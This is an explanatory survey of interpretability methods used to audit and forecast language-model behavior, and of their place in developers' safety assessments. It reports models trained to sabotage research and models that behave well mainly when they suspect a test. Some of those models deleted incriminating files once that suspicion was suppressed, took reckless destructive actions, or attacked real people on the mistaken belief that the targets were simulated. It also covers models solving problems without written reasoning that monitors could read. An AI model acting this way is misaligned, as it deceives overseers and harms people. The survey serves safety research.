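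Szablewski and colleagues varied only how they planted the behavior. They trained 61 small models to each have one of three harmless habits, such as favoring Italian food, and adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. Their most realistic method repeated part of a model's original training with some of the data changed to favor the habit, similar to how a developer might introduce one by accident. Activation oracles identified the habit about 11% of the time in these models, compared with 41% across all the trained models.

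They trained another 96 models on answers from models that already had a habit, and oracles identified the habit in about 16% of them. SAEs gave so little valid signal that the researchers left them out of the main results. Most of the better results required comparing the model with an earlier version that lacked the habit, and an auditor of a new commercial model may have no such version. The models had only about a billion parameters, so larger ones could behave differently, but the experiment shows that the same visible habit can be much harder to identify in one model than in another.

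Artificial training can also make a behavior harder to find, so planted cases may not always be the easy ones. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 19 of these models and found that the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of their general ability. They found this pattern mainly for the logit lens. Some planted models had become poor at ordinary conversation, and one repeated itself endlessly. A tool's failure on a damaged model may not predict how it would do on a healthy one.

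There is some evidence of success in finding natural behaviors, but it comes from conversations with models. One of Anthropic's agents found 7 of 10 planted behaviors by holding hundreds of conversations with each model. It also found unplanned behaviors in Claude 4, including a tendency to drift into a "spiritual bliss" state. Nobody can calculate a detection rate for natural behaviors, because nobody knows how many the agent missed.

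Games can at least test a whole audit, including whether it raises false alarms. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), an auditor at Anthropic examined five models, three of which the company had trained to sabotage its work. The auditor correctly classified all five within two hours, using evidence from their behavior and written reasoning. An automated agent's summary and scores exposed only one of the saboteurs, because evidence from individual conversations was lost among thousands of other conversations. The auditor found the other two by reading the most suspicious conversations.

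Three detections out of three is a small sample. An audit that catches only 37% of sabotaging models would still catch three in a row about 5% of the time. These three were also easy to catch, since Anthropic hadn't trained them to hide. Treutlein and colleagues expect a model to be harder to catch if its sabotage looks like honest mistakes, or if it behaves well whenever it recognizes an audit.

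## Predicting how a model will behave on inputs it has not been tested on

An auditor who finds a hidden objective still has to work out when the model will act on it. Users will give every new model inputs that nobody has tested, so its developers have a similar problem. They need what engineers call predictive capability, the ability to make justified forecasts for conditions outside the tests.

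Researchers have used models' internals to predict whether a model will get a task right, how further training will change its character, and how likely it is to produce a rare output. The evidence that this works is good for correctness on narrow tasks and promising for changes of character. There is hardly any evidence that it works for rare harmful acts, which matter most for safety.

### Why an explanation isn't enough

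Most interpretability research explains behavior that someone has already seen. Such an explanation may be correct and useful, but it can't replace a test, because the test has already taken place.

Several explanations can also fit the same observations. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives an example from machine translation, where an internal feature might represent either gender or a profession usually associated with one gender. Both explanations can hold up when researchers repeat the analysis, but they predict different translations of unfamiliar sentences, so researchers can decide between them by forecasting those translations and checking the results.

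*Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) notes that people have long valued explanations because someone who knows how a system works should be able to predict what it will do next. Yet interpretability researchers seldom check their explanations on new inputs, according to *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025). They more often change a model's activations and check whether the output changes as expected.

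The deception probes described earlier don't fill this gap, since they mostly classify a response the model is already giving. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) trained linear probes to predict, from a partly written chain of thought, how likely a behavior is to occur later. The features that predicted a behavior differed in important ways from those that detect it once it has happened, so a probe that detects a behavior well may be poor at predicting it.

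### Swapping part of one run into another

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a known mechanism can predict when a model's answers will be right. In one task, the model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". The paper starts from an explanation in earlier research that the model works out whether the answer is the first or the second name, then copies the name in that position.

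A causal intervention can check this explanation:

1. Run the model on the sentence about Mary and John and record its activations. The answer is "Mary", the first name.
2. Do the same with "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Anna gave a drink to". The answer is "Peter", the second name.
3. Run the sentence about Mary and John again, but replace the part of the activations that supposedly holds the position with the same part from the run about Anna and Peter.
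4. Read the new answer. If the explanation is right, it is "John", the second name in the sentence about Mary and John.

Neither original run gave "John" as the answer, so this result would be good evidence that the replaced part carries the position rather than the name.

That part is usually a set of directions in the activations. If the rows of a matrix Q are those directions, each at right angles to the others and of length 1, the new activation is

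r_new = r₁ − QᵀQ r₁ + QᵀQ r₂

where r₁ comes from the run about Mary and r₂ from the run about Anna. For example, if r₁ = (3, 1), r₂ = (−2, 5) and the only direction is (1, 0), the new activation is (−2, 1). A search procedure adjusts Q until as many swaps as possible give the answers that the explanation predicts.

Huang and colleagues use these directions to make predictions in two ways. In the first, counterfactual simulation, they take the position value from a new prompt and insert it into many prompts that the model answers correctly. If the results consistently match the explanation, the model has probably computed the position correctly, and they predict that its answer to the new prompt is right. If the results are erratic, they predict an error.

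Value probing takes less computation. It trains a linear classifier to read the position from the same directions, then treats low confidence as a sign of a wrong answer. Neither method needs examples of wrong answers, which helps when errors are rare.

The other four tasks were judging whether a price falls within a range, recalling facts, answering multiple-choice questions, and following an instruction to behave as if the model had forgotten the Harry Potter books. The researchers used Llama 3 8B and changed prompt details that shouldn't affect the answer, choosing changes that made the model less accurate. The table gives AUROC for five of the ten changes. The first column uses the model's confidence in its own output, with the best of four versions in each row. The second uses an ordinary probe on the last token of the prompt.

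| Task and change | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, different currency format | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Choosing a name, different language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Recalling facts, different examples in the prompt | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Multiple choice, distracting text added | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter instruction, longer prompt | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |

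Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes and improved the average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. Results on familiar prompts can mislead. On the price task, the ordinary probe had a higher AUROC than the simulation on familiar prompts (0.955 versus 0.907), but it lost most of its predictive value when the currency format changed. It probably relied on features that accompany right answers only on familiar prompts.

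Counterfactual simulation depends on someone already knowing the mechanism. The gain was small on multiple-choice exams, which cover subjects from law to algebra that share little except the format. The method also requires running the model on each prompt. It can flag a doubtful answer while the model is in use, but developers can't use it before release to estimate how often the model will fail on prompts that nobody has written yet.

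The competition described in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that. Entrants are given a mathematical olympiad problem that a model has solved, and have to predict whether the model would fail on most altered versions of it, such as the same triangle with different side lengths. The final test is properly blind because its 30 problems are secret. It covers about 240 combinations of problem and model.

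In a trial on a small sample, the organizers' linear probe was right up to 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier based on the model's confidence during its reasoning reached 69%. Both results varied a lot between parts of the sample, so the probe may be little better than guessing.

### When right answers hide different rules

Li and Kaufmann's team trained 270 small models to judge sequences of parentheses. In the training data, every sequence with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses was also properly nested, so a model could get every answer right by either counting the parentheses or checking the nesting. The two rules give different answers only on a sequence like "())(", which has two of each but closes a parenthesis before opening it.

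The researchers tried to predict each model's rule without using any such sequence. They looked at attention, the part of a layer that moves information between tokens. Each attention head gives every earlier token a weight. In some heads, the weights distinguished positions where closing parentheses outnumbered opening ones from other positions, which a model would need to do to check nesting.

Among the models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head went on to follow the nesting rule on most of the new sequences. But 32% of the models that did so had no such head, so its absence was much weaker evidence that a model would not follow the rule.

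On models left out of the fitting, the internal pattern predicted the rule with an AUROC of 0.85. The training settings alone, such as the number of layers, gave 0.95, so anyone who knew them could have predicted the rule better without looking inside the models. For combinations of settings missing from the fitting data, the internal pattern had an AUROC of 0.73, while the settings fell to 0.54, close to guessing. A developer with a new kind of model would face this second case, and 0.73 is a modest result.

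The attention pattern also couldn't reveal an odd failure in the smallest models, which had one layer. Eighteen of them judged new sequences mainly by the first symbol, a rule that would have caused many errors on familiar sequences. None of the one-layer models had the pattern, so its absence couldn't distinguish these 18 from the models that used counting.

Some of the heads that predicted the nesting rule interfered with it. When the researchers made the attention weights uniform, models with these heads followed the rule more closely. This seems to conflict with Huang and colleagues' finding that the best predictors are features the model uses. However, Huang's team predicted individual answers from one model, whereas Li and colleagues predicted differences between models trained in similar ways. Even if a side effect of learning a rule interferes with that rule, it can still distinguish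 models that learned the rule from those that didn't.

Such a forecast is risky when the training changes, because the side effect may disappear while the rule remains. It resembles a lift prediction that is right only because errors cancel. Causal tests on familiar inputs can also mislead, because a mechanism that looks unimportant in them may still matter in unusual cases. Making the attention uniform lowered accuracy on familiar sequences by only 0.6% on average, and the effects on familiar and new sequences were only weakly correlated (0.24).

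The researchers got a similar result with 79 models that turn English sentences into questions, where a different attention pattern gave an AUROC of 0.76. Both experiments needed many models whose behavior on new inputs the researchers could measure, but a company can't train hundreds of copies of its largest model to learn which patterns are informative.

### How much circuit tracing accounts for

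Huang's and Li's teams knew which mechanism to look for. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic method meant to find the mechanism behind a model's answer to any prompt.

Besides attention, most layers of a language model contain a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. The researchers train a substitute for the MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it uses the activations it reads at each layer to approximate the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, rather than to reconstruct the activations themselves.

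Substituting the transcoder for the MLPs produces a replacement model. For an 18-layer research model, the largest replacement had 10 million features and predicted the same next token as the original 50% of the time. The test covered only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so the two models would probably agree more often on easier text.

Because small errors build up from layer to layer, the researchers make a separate version of the substitute for each prompt. They add a correction wherever it differs from the original and keep the original's attention weights fixed. This forces the output to match exactly, so the match is no evidence that the mechanism is right. They use this version to draw an attribution graph, which shows how strongly each feature influenced other features and the answer.

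*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used such graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin", and the graph shows features for Texas as an intermediate step. When the researchers suppressed those features and activated ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This successful prediction about an intervention strongly supports the explanation for that prompt.

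The graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the team tried. Even in those cases, the team says it captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. In one example from the 18-layer model, 61% of the influence on the output could be traced through features back to the prompt. The rest began in the corrections, which nobody can interpret.

Holding the attention weights fixed leaves another gap. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945, when asked when World War II ended. The graph traced the answer to features marking B as correct, but it did not show how the model had recognized the right year.

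The method also did badly on a malware request written with scrambled spelling and capitals. Correction terms made up almost everything on the scrambled words, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused. This is a serious weakness for forecasting, because a developer would most want forecasts for unusual prompts. Each graph also describes only one prompt, so a researcher still has to show that the same mechanism operates on others.

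Later work has filled some of the gaps. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the tracing to attention in a study of how a model counts. According to Li and colleagues, Gurnee's team used the attention patterns to predict a specific way to mislead the model, then built an example that confirmed the prediction, though only for this one narrow skill. *ADAG* (2026) uses the model's own neurons instead of a trained substitute and writes the descriptions automatically, but it still doesn't trace how the attention weights arise.

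### How fine-tuning will change a model

Developers often fine-tune a finished model, meaning they train it further on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning can change the model's behavior on subjects far from those in the examples. For instance, a model fine-tuned on insecure computer code or bad medical advice may give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

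Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (2025) introduced a way to measure such changes inside the model. Researchers record the model's activations when it is instructed to be evil and when it is instructed to be kind, then subtract one average from the other. The difference is a direction for evil, and the position of a model's activations along that direction roughly measures how strongly the model shows the trait.

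Researchers can also measure training data along this direction before training a model on the data. Suppose the direction is (0.6, 0.8), the model's usual answers have average activations of (1, 1), and the answers in the new training data average (3, 2). Along the direction, the usual answers are at 1.4 and the new ones are at 3.4. The new answers are further toward the trait, so researchers would predict that training on them will strengthen it. *DataShield* (2026) uses a similar calculation, with a direction for compliance, to find training examples that would weaken a model's safety.

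This approach assumes that the direction keeps its meaning during training, and some evidence supports that assumption. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that directions from early in a model's training could still change the behavior of the finished model. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) reports that measurements made before fine-tuning were consistent with how strongly the models showed a trait afterward.

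In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) made a more detailed forecast. They averaged the original model's activations on the fine-tuning prompts and measured how far each of 822 other prompts lay from that average. After fine-tuning the model, they had another AI model score how evil its answers to those 822 prompts were.

The closer a prompt was to the training data, the more evil the answer tended to be. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, the Spearman correlation between a prompt's distance from the training data and how evil the answer was averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. This is good evidence that a model's internals before fine-tuning contain information about where the harm will appear.

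The forecast for a single prompt would be less accurate, because the researchers averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts before calculating the correlation. They also reported results from the best layer for each model, although many other layers showed the same pattern. Their scoring model agreed only moderately with human judges (a correlation of 0.60). For three of the four sets of training data, prompts that allowed more freedom in the answer also tended to lie closer, which may explain part of the result.

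*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* also disputes the idea that fine-tuning gives a model a general evil persona. Models instructed to be evil did not show the same relation to distance. Directions for misalignment also differed with the training data. Removing the direction found in a model trained on insecure code made a model trained on bad medical advice more misaligned. A developer who relies on one trait direction for every kind of training data could therefore get a badly wrong forecast.

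*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) also found that activations before fine-tuning could predict alignment scores afterward, but it tested only one fine-tuning method, which adjusts a small number of added weights. A developer can measure the model again during training rather than rely entirely on the forecast. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) does this at every saved checkpoint, using trait directions from the original model.

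### Forecasts shortly before the model acts

A forecast is stronger evidence if researchers register it before seeing the results, for the same reason that regulators agree on radome test cases in advance. *The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) reports preregistered tests of forecasting AI agents' unauthorized actions from their activations. The forecasts had an AUROC of only 0.58 just after the agent learned the decisive fact and 0.94 at the moment of decision, when monitors that read the text did as well or slightly better. An alarm at the last moment can still be useful, but a developer can't use it to learn before release which situations will lead to such actions.

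*Context–Answer Metamodels* (2026) trains a second model to predict the first model's average activations across many possible answers to a prompt, before the first model has written any of its answer. The training used up to 500,000 prompts. The predictions carried over to two other sets of prompts without retraining, and they kept some of the information needed to predict behavior. This could help testers find which of the prompts they already have occasionally produce bad answers, without generating many answers to each one.

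### Rare harmful acts

If a model does something harmful on one prompt in a billion, random testing will almost certainly miss it, but it would happen about once a day in a service that handles a billion prompts a day. The rate can also change after testing. *Low probability estimation*, a talk by Hilton (2025), gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

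Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried to estimate the probability of a rare output without first observing it. They used small models of one to four layers and a precisely defined set of possible inputs. The rare output was a particular token that was unlikely to be the model's top choice for the next token.

One approach searches for inputs that cause the rare output, then corrects for how much more likely the search made them. If the search makes an input a million times as likely as usual, each occurrence counts as a millionth of an occurrence. Another approach studies the activations on ordinary inputs and extrapolates to the extreme values that would produce the rare output. Both did better than plain random sampling, and the search did best.

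Extrapolation is difficult because rare events depend on the extremes of a distribution, where there are no data. Suppose the output occurs when some internal value is at least six standard deviations above its average. The probability is about one in a billion if the value is normally distributed, but about one in 53,000 if it follows a logistic distribution, which looks similar near the middle. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that activations that aren't normally distributed can bias an earlier method of this kind. It proposes another activation-based method for outputs with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000.

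These experiments are still far from predicting a harmful act. An agent that sabotages a project may take hundreds of steps, and nobody can precisely define the set of situations it will meet. A search for triggers could also miss one that depends on a long and unusual history.

The Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did their work, hopes eventually to calculate such properties from a model's weights without running it on examples. If this worked for the most capable models, it could reveal during training that a model was only pretending to share its developers' aims. Its paper *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* gives results for networks with random weights, which haven't yet learned anything.

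## Internal evidence in safety assessments of new models

Nobody can yet forecast a model's rare harmful acts from its weights, but AI companies still have to decide whether each new model is safe enough to release. Most publish their evidence in a system card, a long report released with the model. Anthropic first included interpretability work in a system card in September 2025, for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Since then it has used this work mostly to judge how far it can trust its behavioral tests, which it still runs.

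### When a model recognizes the test

An airplane stalls at the same angle whether or not anyone is measuring it. A language model reads its test as text, so it may detect that a situation looks artificial, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and act differently. If a model behaves well only because the situation looks like a test, its results are a poor guide to how it will behave in real use.

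Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Sonnet 4.5 notes that car crash tests don't have the problem of the test subject recognizing the test. In one clumsy test, a simulated user kept reversing its political opinions, and the model replied that people don't change their minds that way and that it thought it was being tested. Similar remarks or refusals appeared in about 13% of transcripts from an AI auditor that acts out unusual scenarios.

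Outside testers also saw signs that the model recognized tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that an early version of the model mentioned being tested in 16.6% of the institute's scenarios, compared with 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception, found no strategic deception in its scenarios but could not rule out that the model behaved honestly partly because it recognized the tests.

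Anthropic gave several reasons not to be too worried. The scenarios that prompted such remarks would also have looked odd to a human reader, and many subtler ones prompted none. The model behaved similarly in tests, in training and in trial use. But trial use rarely gives an AI a tempting chance to commit fraud or sabotage, so this similarity is only modest evidence of how the model would behave in those cases. A model may also recognize a test without mentioning it, and researchers have to look at its activations to find out.

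### Suppressing the suspicion

Anthropic's researchers first used a sparse autoencoder to compare an early version of Sonnet 4.5 with the finished one. On tests designed to elicit misbehavior, the features that strengthened most during training included several for fake, suspicious or fictional content. Features hardly changed on ordinary documents.

To find out whether these features affected behavior, the researchers used steering, which means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs, or subtracting it. If h is an activation and d is a direction of length 1, suppressing the direction gives

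h′ = h − αd

where α sets the strength. Suppose h = (3, 1) and d = (0.6, 0.8), so that the activation measures 2.6 along d. With α = 2, the new activation is (1.8, −0.6), which measures only 0.6 along d.

The team tried 14 directions, ten of which were features from the autoencoder. They computed the other four by subtracting the model's activations on one short text from its activations on another. One such pair had a text that introduces a fictional scenario and a text that introduces a real one. They set the strength of the push by trial and error, since a weak push changes nothing and a strong one makes the model write nonsense.

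The table shows the results on three sets of tests that give the model a chance to do something harmful, such as destroying evidence.

| Test | Mentioned being tested, without steering | Harmful actions, without steering | Harmful actions, with suspicion suppressed | Harmful actions by Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented temptations (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0 | Up to 8% or 9% | About 11% |
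| Sabotage of research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0 | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 | Not reported |

On the invented temptations, every direction reduced the remarks about testing. Most directions led to harmful actions on 5% of the prompts or fewer, and some led to none. In a control, suppressing ten randomly chosen features at the same strength produced no harmful actions, which shows that the harmful actions seen with the directions did not come simply from disrupting the model.

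In one scenario, the model plays an assistant that has been leaking company material and could delete the files before an inspection. It normally refused to delete them and did not mention a test. When the researchers suppressed a direction in the model's activations associated with being tested, it deleted the files. The model may therefore have refused partly because it suspected a test.

The samples are small, so even a model with no harmful actions on 100 prompts could have a true rate as high as about 3% on similar prompts. The difference between 9 harmful actions in 100 and Sonnet 4's 11 could also easily be due to chance. The first test therefore doesn't establish that Sonnet 4.5 remained safer than its predecessor once the suspicion was suppressed, though the sabotage test is much stronger evidence that it did.

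Anthropic could not rule out that some directions combine suspicion with ethical restraint, in which case subtracting them would weaken both. The company thinks this is less likely because the paired texts don't refer to good or bad conduct. Without steering, the features were only weakly related to behavior. In 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model, they predicted harmful actions only slightly better than chance when the model had not mentioned a test. Suspicion therefore seems to be one of many influences on the model's behavior.

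Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5's good behavior depended partly on recognizing when it was being tested, but that the model was at least comparable to earlier ones. Overall, Anthropic judged it very likely one of the most trustworthy models released so far. The company recommended making audits of a model's internals a standard part of testing before release. It warned that even a perfect understanding of a model's behavior in contrived tests would probably not be enough, and that developers need to see how the model acts in realistic, high-stakes settings. Anthropic based its formal decision about which safeguards to apply on tests of dangerous capabilities.

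This reverses the usual order in aviation, where engineers use tests to check an analysis. Anthropic used an analysis to check its tests.

### What later system cards add

Anthropic repeated the suppression experiments in a later card. It also studied how a model's internals conflate role-play with deception, a problem for deception probes too.

The next large step came in April 2026 with Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that interpretability tools showed the model suspecting a test in about 29% of behavioral test transcripts without writing so in its reasoning, so a reader of the transcripts alone would have missed it. According to a summary of the card, *Evaluation Awareness*, suppressing the directions related to this suspicion made the model more willing to help people misuse it, but had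 limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. Even when steered this way, the model misbehaved less than two older models did without steering.

Internal evidence can also change how a developer interprets bad behavior. Tests showed that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Anthropic concluded from the model's internals that it was aware, while acting, that these actions were transgressive. This conclusion helps diagnose the fault, because a model that misunderstands its limits needs different training from one that ignores them. However, the model's awareness is much harder to check than its actions.

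The latest results are for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as the same underlying model with different safeguards. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from the behavioral audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal evidence connected the awareness to something the model chose to do. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, gives the share of transcripts that scored this high:

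| Model | Share of transcripts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

As cheema complains, Anthropic's card gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness improved or worsened Mythos 5.2's behavior. The criticism is fair, because the Sonnet 4.5 experiments had produced such an estimate a year earlier. Anthropic had reported that the internals of Claude Sonnet 5, another 2026 model, could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this had affected its behavior only modestly so far.

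The 43% also depends on a judge's reading of what caused a choice. Karvonen and colleagues found that interpretability tools did not help one model predict which prompt edits would change another model's behavior. They used different models and tools, but their result is a reason to check such causal readings, for example by steering.

### What moved the risk rating

Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which combine many kinds of evidence into an overall judgment. The April 2026 *Alignment Risk Update* for Mythos Preview drew on experience with earlier models, monitoring of training, and studies of capabilities such as keeping secrets.

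Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe misalignment across all of a model's behavior is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It bases this on four claims, which concern experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, the training the current models received, and the results of the alignment assessment. Interpretability contributes mainly to the last claim.

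None of these four claims supports a chance lower than "unlikely", so the stronger conclusion depends on their not sharing a weakness. Evaluation awareness could be such a weakness, because earlier models may have recognized their tests too. One limitation Anthropic lists in the report is that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

That summer, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". The system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models entered real outside systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic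 therefore changed its estimate because of how the models behaved in tests.

Outsiders can check little of this. The evaluation organization METR reviewed the August report's section on misalignment, but its reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, although it asked for no redactions. The reviewers expect different terms in future, since Anthropic has announced deeper access for independent evaluators. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* notes that some headline results depend on internal testing methods that outsiders can't use, and that this is common across the industry.

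The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agrees that the misalignment risk from Mythos 5.2 is still low. But Mowshowitz also writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Anthropic's marginal risk judgments are ultimately "a function of vibes", because the company gathers a lot of data and then decides without a fixed threshold. Alonso and the organizers of the fairing exercise faced the same problem in aviation, where nobody had agreed how much confidence was enough.

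### Written reasoning at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has relied more on the reasoning its models write before they answer. For its August 2025 system card on GPT-5, it used another model to search that reasoning for signs of deception. This flagged 2.1% of GPT-5's responses, compared with 4.8% for the older o3. For its November 2025 safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google relied mainly on behavioral tests of capability. For example, it tested how well the model could reason about its own situation, on the argument that a model without such skills could not deceive its overseers for long.

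Written reasoning is easier to interpret than activations, but it is useful only if the model needs to write its reasoning down. AISI has tested how hard a mathematics problem models can solve without writing out their reasoning. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* that GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a previous best of about 6 minutes. Mills (2026) suggests in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that models may be getting both safer and harder to monitor.

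AISI published that result on December 2, 2026, as part of a wider study of oversight. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the team had expected. *Loss of Oversight*, published in May by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, used 25 expert interviews to help forecast how audits, monitoring and investigations would change.

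### Suspicion in 96% of cases

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the post that accompanied the December study, reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Anthropic's figure of 43% is compatible with this, because Anthropic used different tests and counted how often awareness of being evaluated seemed to shape a choice.

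Suppose a model does nothing harmful in 1,000 test runs. If it acts as it would in real use, an evaluator can say with 95% confidence that its true rate of harmful behavior is below about 0.3%. But if it suspects a test in 96% of the runs and always behaves well when it does, only the other 40 runs are informative, and the upper limit rises to about 7%. Assuming that it always behaves well when it suspects a test is pessimistic, because a model can consider that it might be in a test and still act as it normally would.

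In the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk et al., 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research and whether they could distinguish tests from real use. In later tests, neither Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 attempted such sabotage spontaneously. AISI called this encouraging but could not rule out that the models behaved differently because they knew they were being tested.

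A model's suspicion that a situation is simulated can make its behavior worse as well as better. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

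An evaluator therefore can't correct for suspicion by assuming that real behavior is always somewhat worse than test behavior. Newer models did better in the recreated situation, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Internal evidence ought to help settle questions like this.

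### Two replies

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that evaluators need deeper access to models because evaluation awareness increasingly affects black-box tests for deception and similar behavior. The 29% result for Mythos Preview supports this, since Anthropic would have underestimated the model's suspicion of being tested if it had read only the model's output.

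The other response is that nobody can validate an internal measure without trustworthy tests to compare it with. Researchers can check a measure of suspicion against cases where the model writes that it suspects a test, but they don't need the measure in those cases. They can't use the same check to confirm that the measure detects suspicion the model doesn't write down. They also can't easily show that a steered model acts as it would in real use, because steering might change other things too.

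Both responses are right, but the second is less conclusive than it sounds, because researchers can test a method on a planted behavior, as in an auditing game. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (Hua, Qin and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to add type hints, a kind of annotation, to its code only when it believed it was being tested. Steering made the model act as if it were in real use, even when the prompt contained a clear sign of a test. The researchers had calculated the steering direction from the model as it was before this training, so they had not fitted it to the planted habit. This result validates the method on a planted behavior, although natural behaviors may be harder to change.

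Researchers could also test internal measures on recorded incidents in which a test accidentally reached the real world, because they know what was real and what the model did. But serious incidents are rare. After finding the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from other tests and from training, for signs of internet access. It reviewed the 9.2 million that its first scan flagged and found no further incidents of similar severity.

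Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful behavior as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning suggests it believed it was in a simulation. This is sensible, and it means that tests keep much of their value for finding faults even when a model suspects it is being tested. That suspicion is the biggest problem when a developer wants to use good behavior in tests as proof that a model is safe.

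### Goals for interpretability

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that the company aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. His own forecast was more cautious. He bet that the field would get there within five to ten years.

With 2027 a few weeks away, Anthropic uses interpretability far more widely than it did when Amodei wrote that, and its tools regularly find things the models don't write down. But reliable detection requires a known detection rate, and the best public measurements are discouraging. In AuditBench, a large test of models with planted behaviors, adding internal tools made almost no difference on average. Amodei's longer-term forecast still looks plausible.

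In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained that they had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely. They would instead choose problems that matter directly for safety, try simple methods first and measure progress on tasks with a clear result. The misuse probes Google has since deployed in Gemini fit this approach well, because researchers can measure how many attacks the probes miss.
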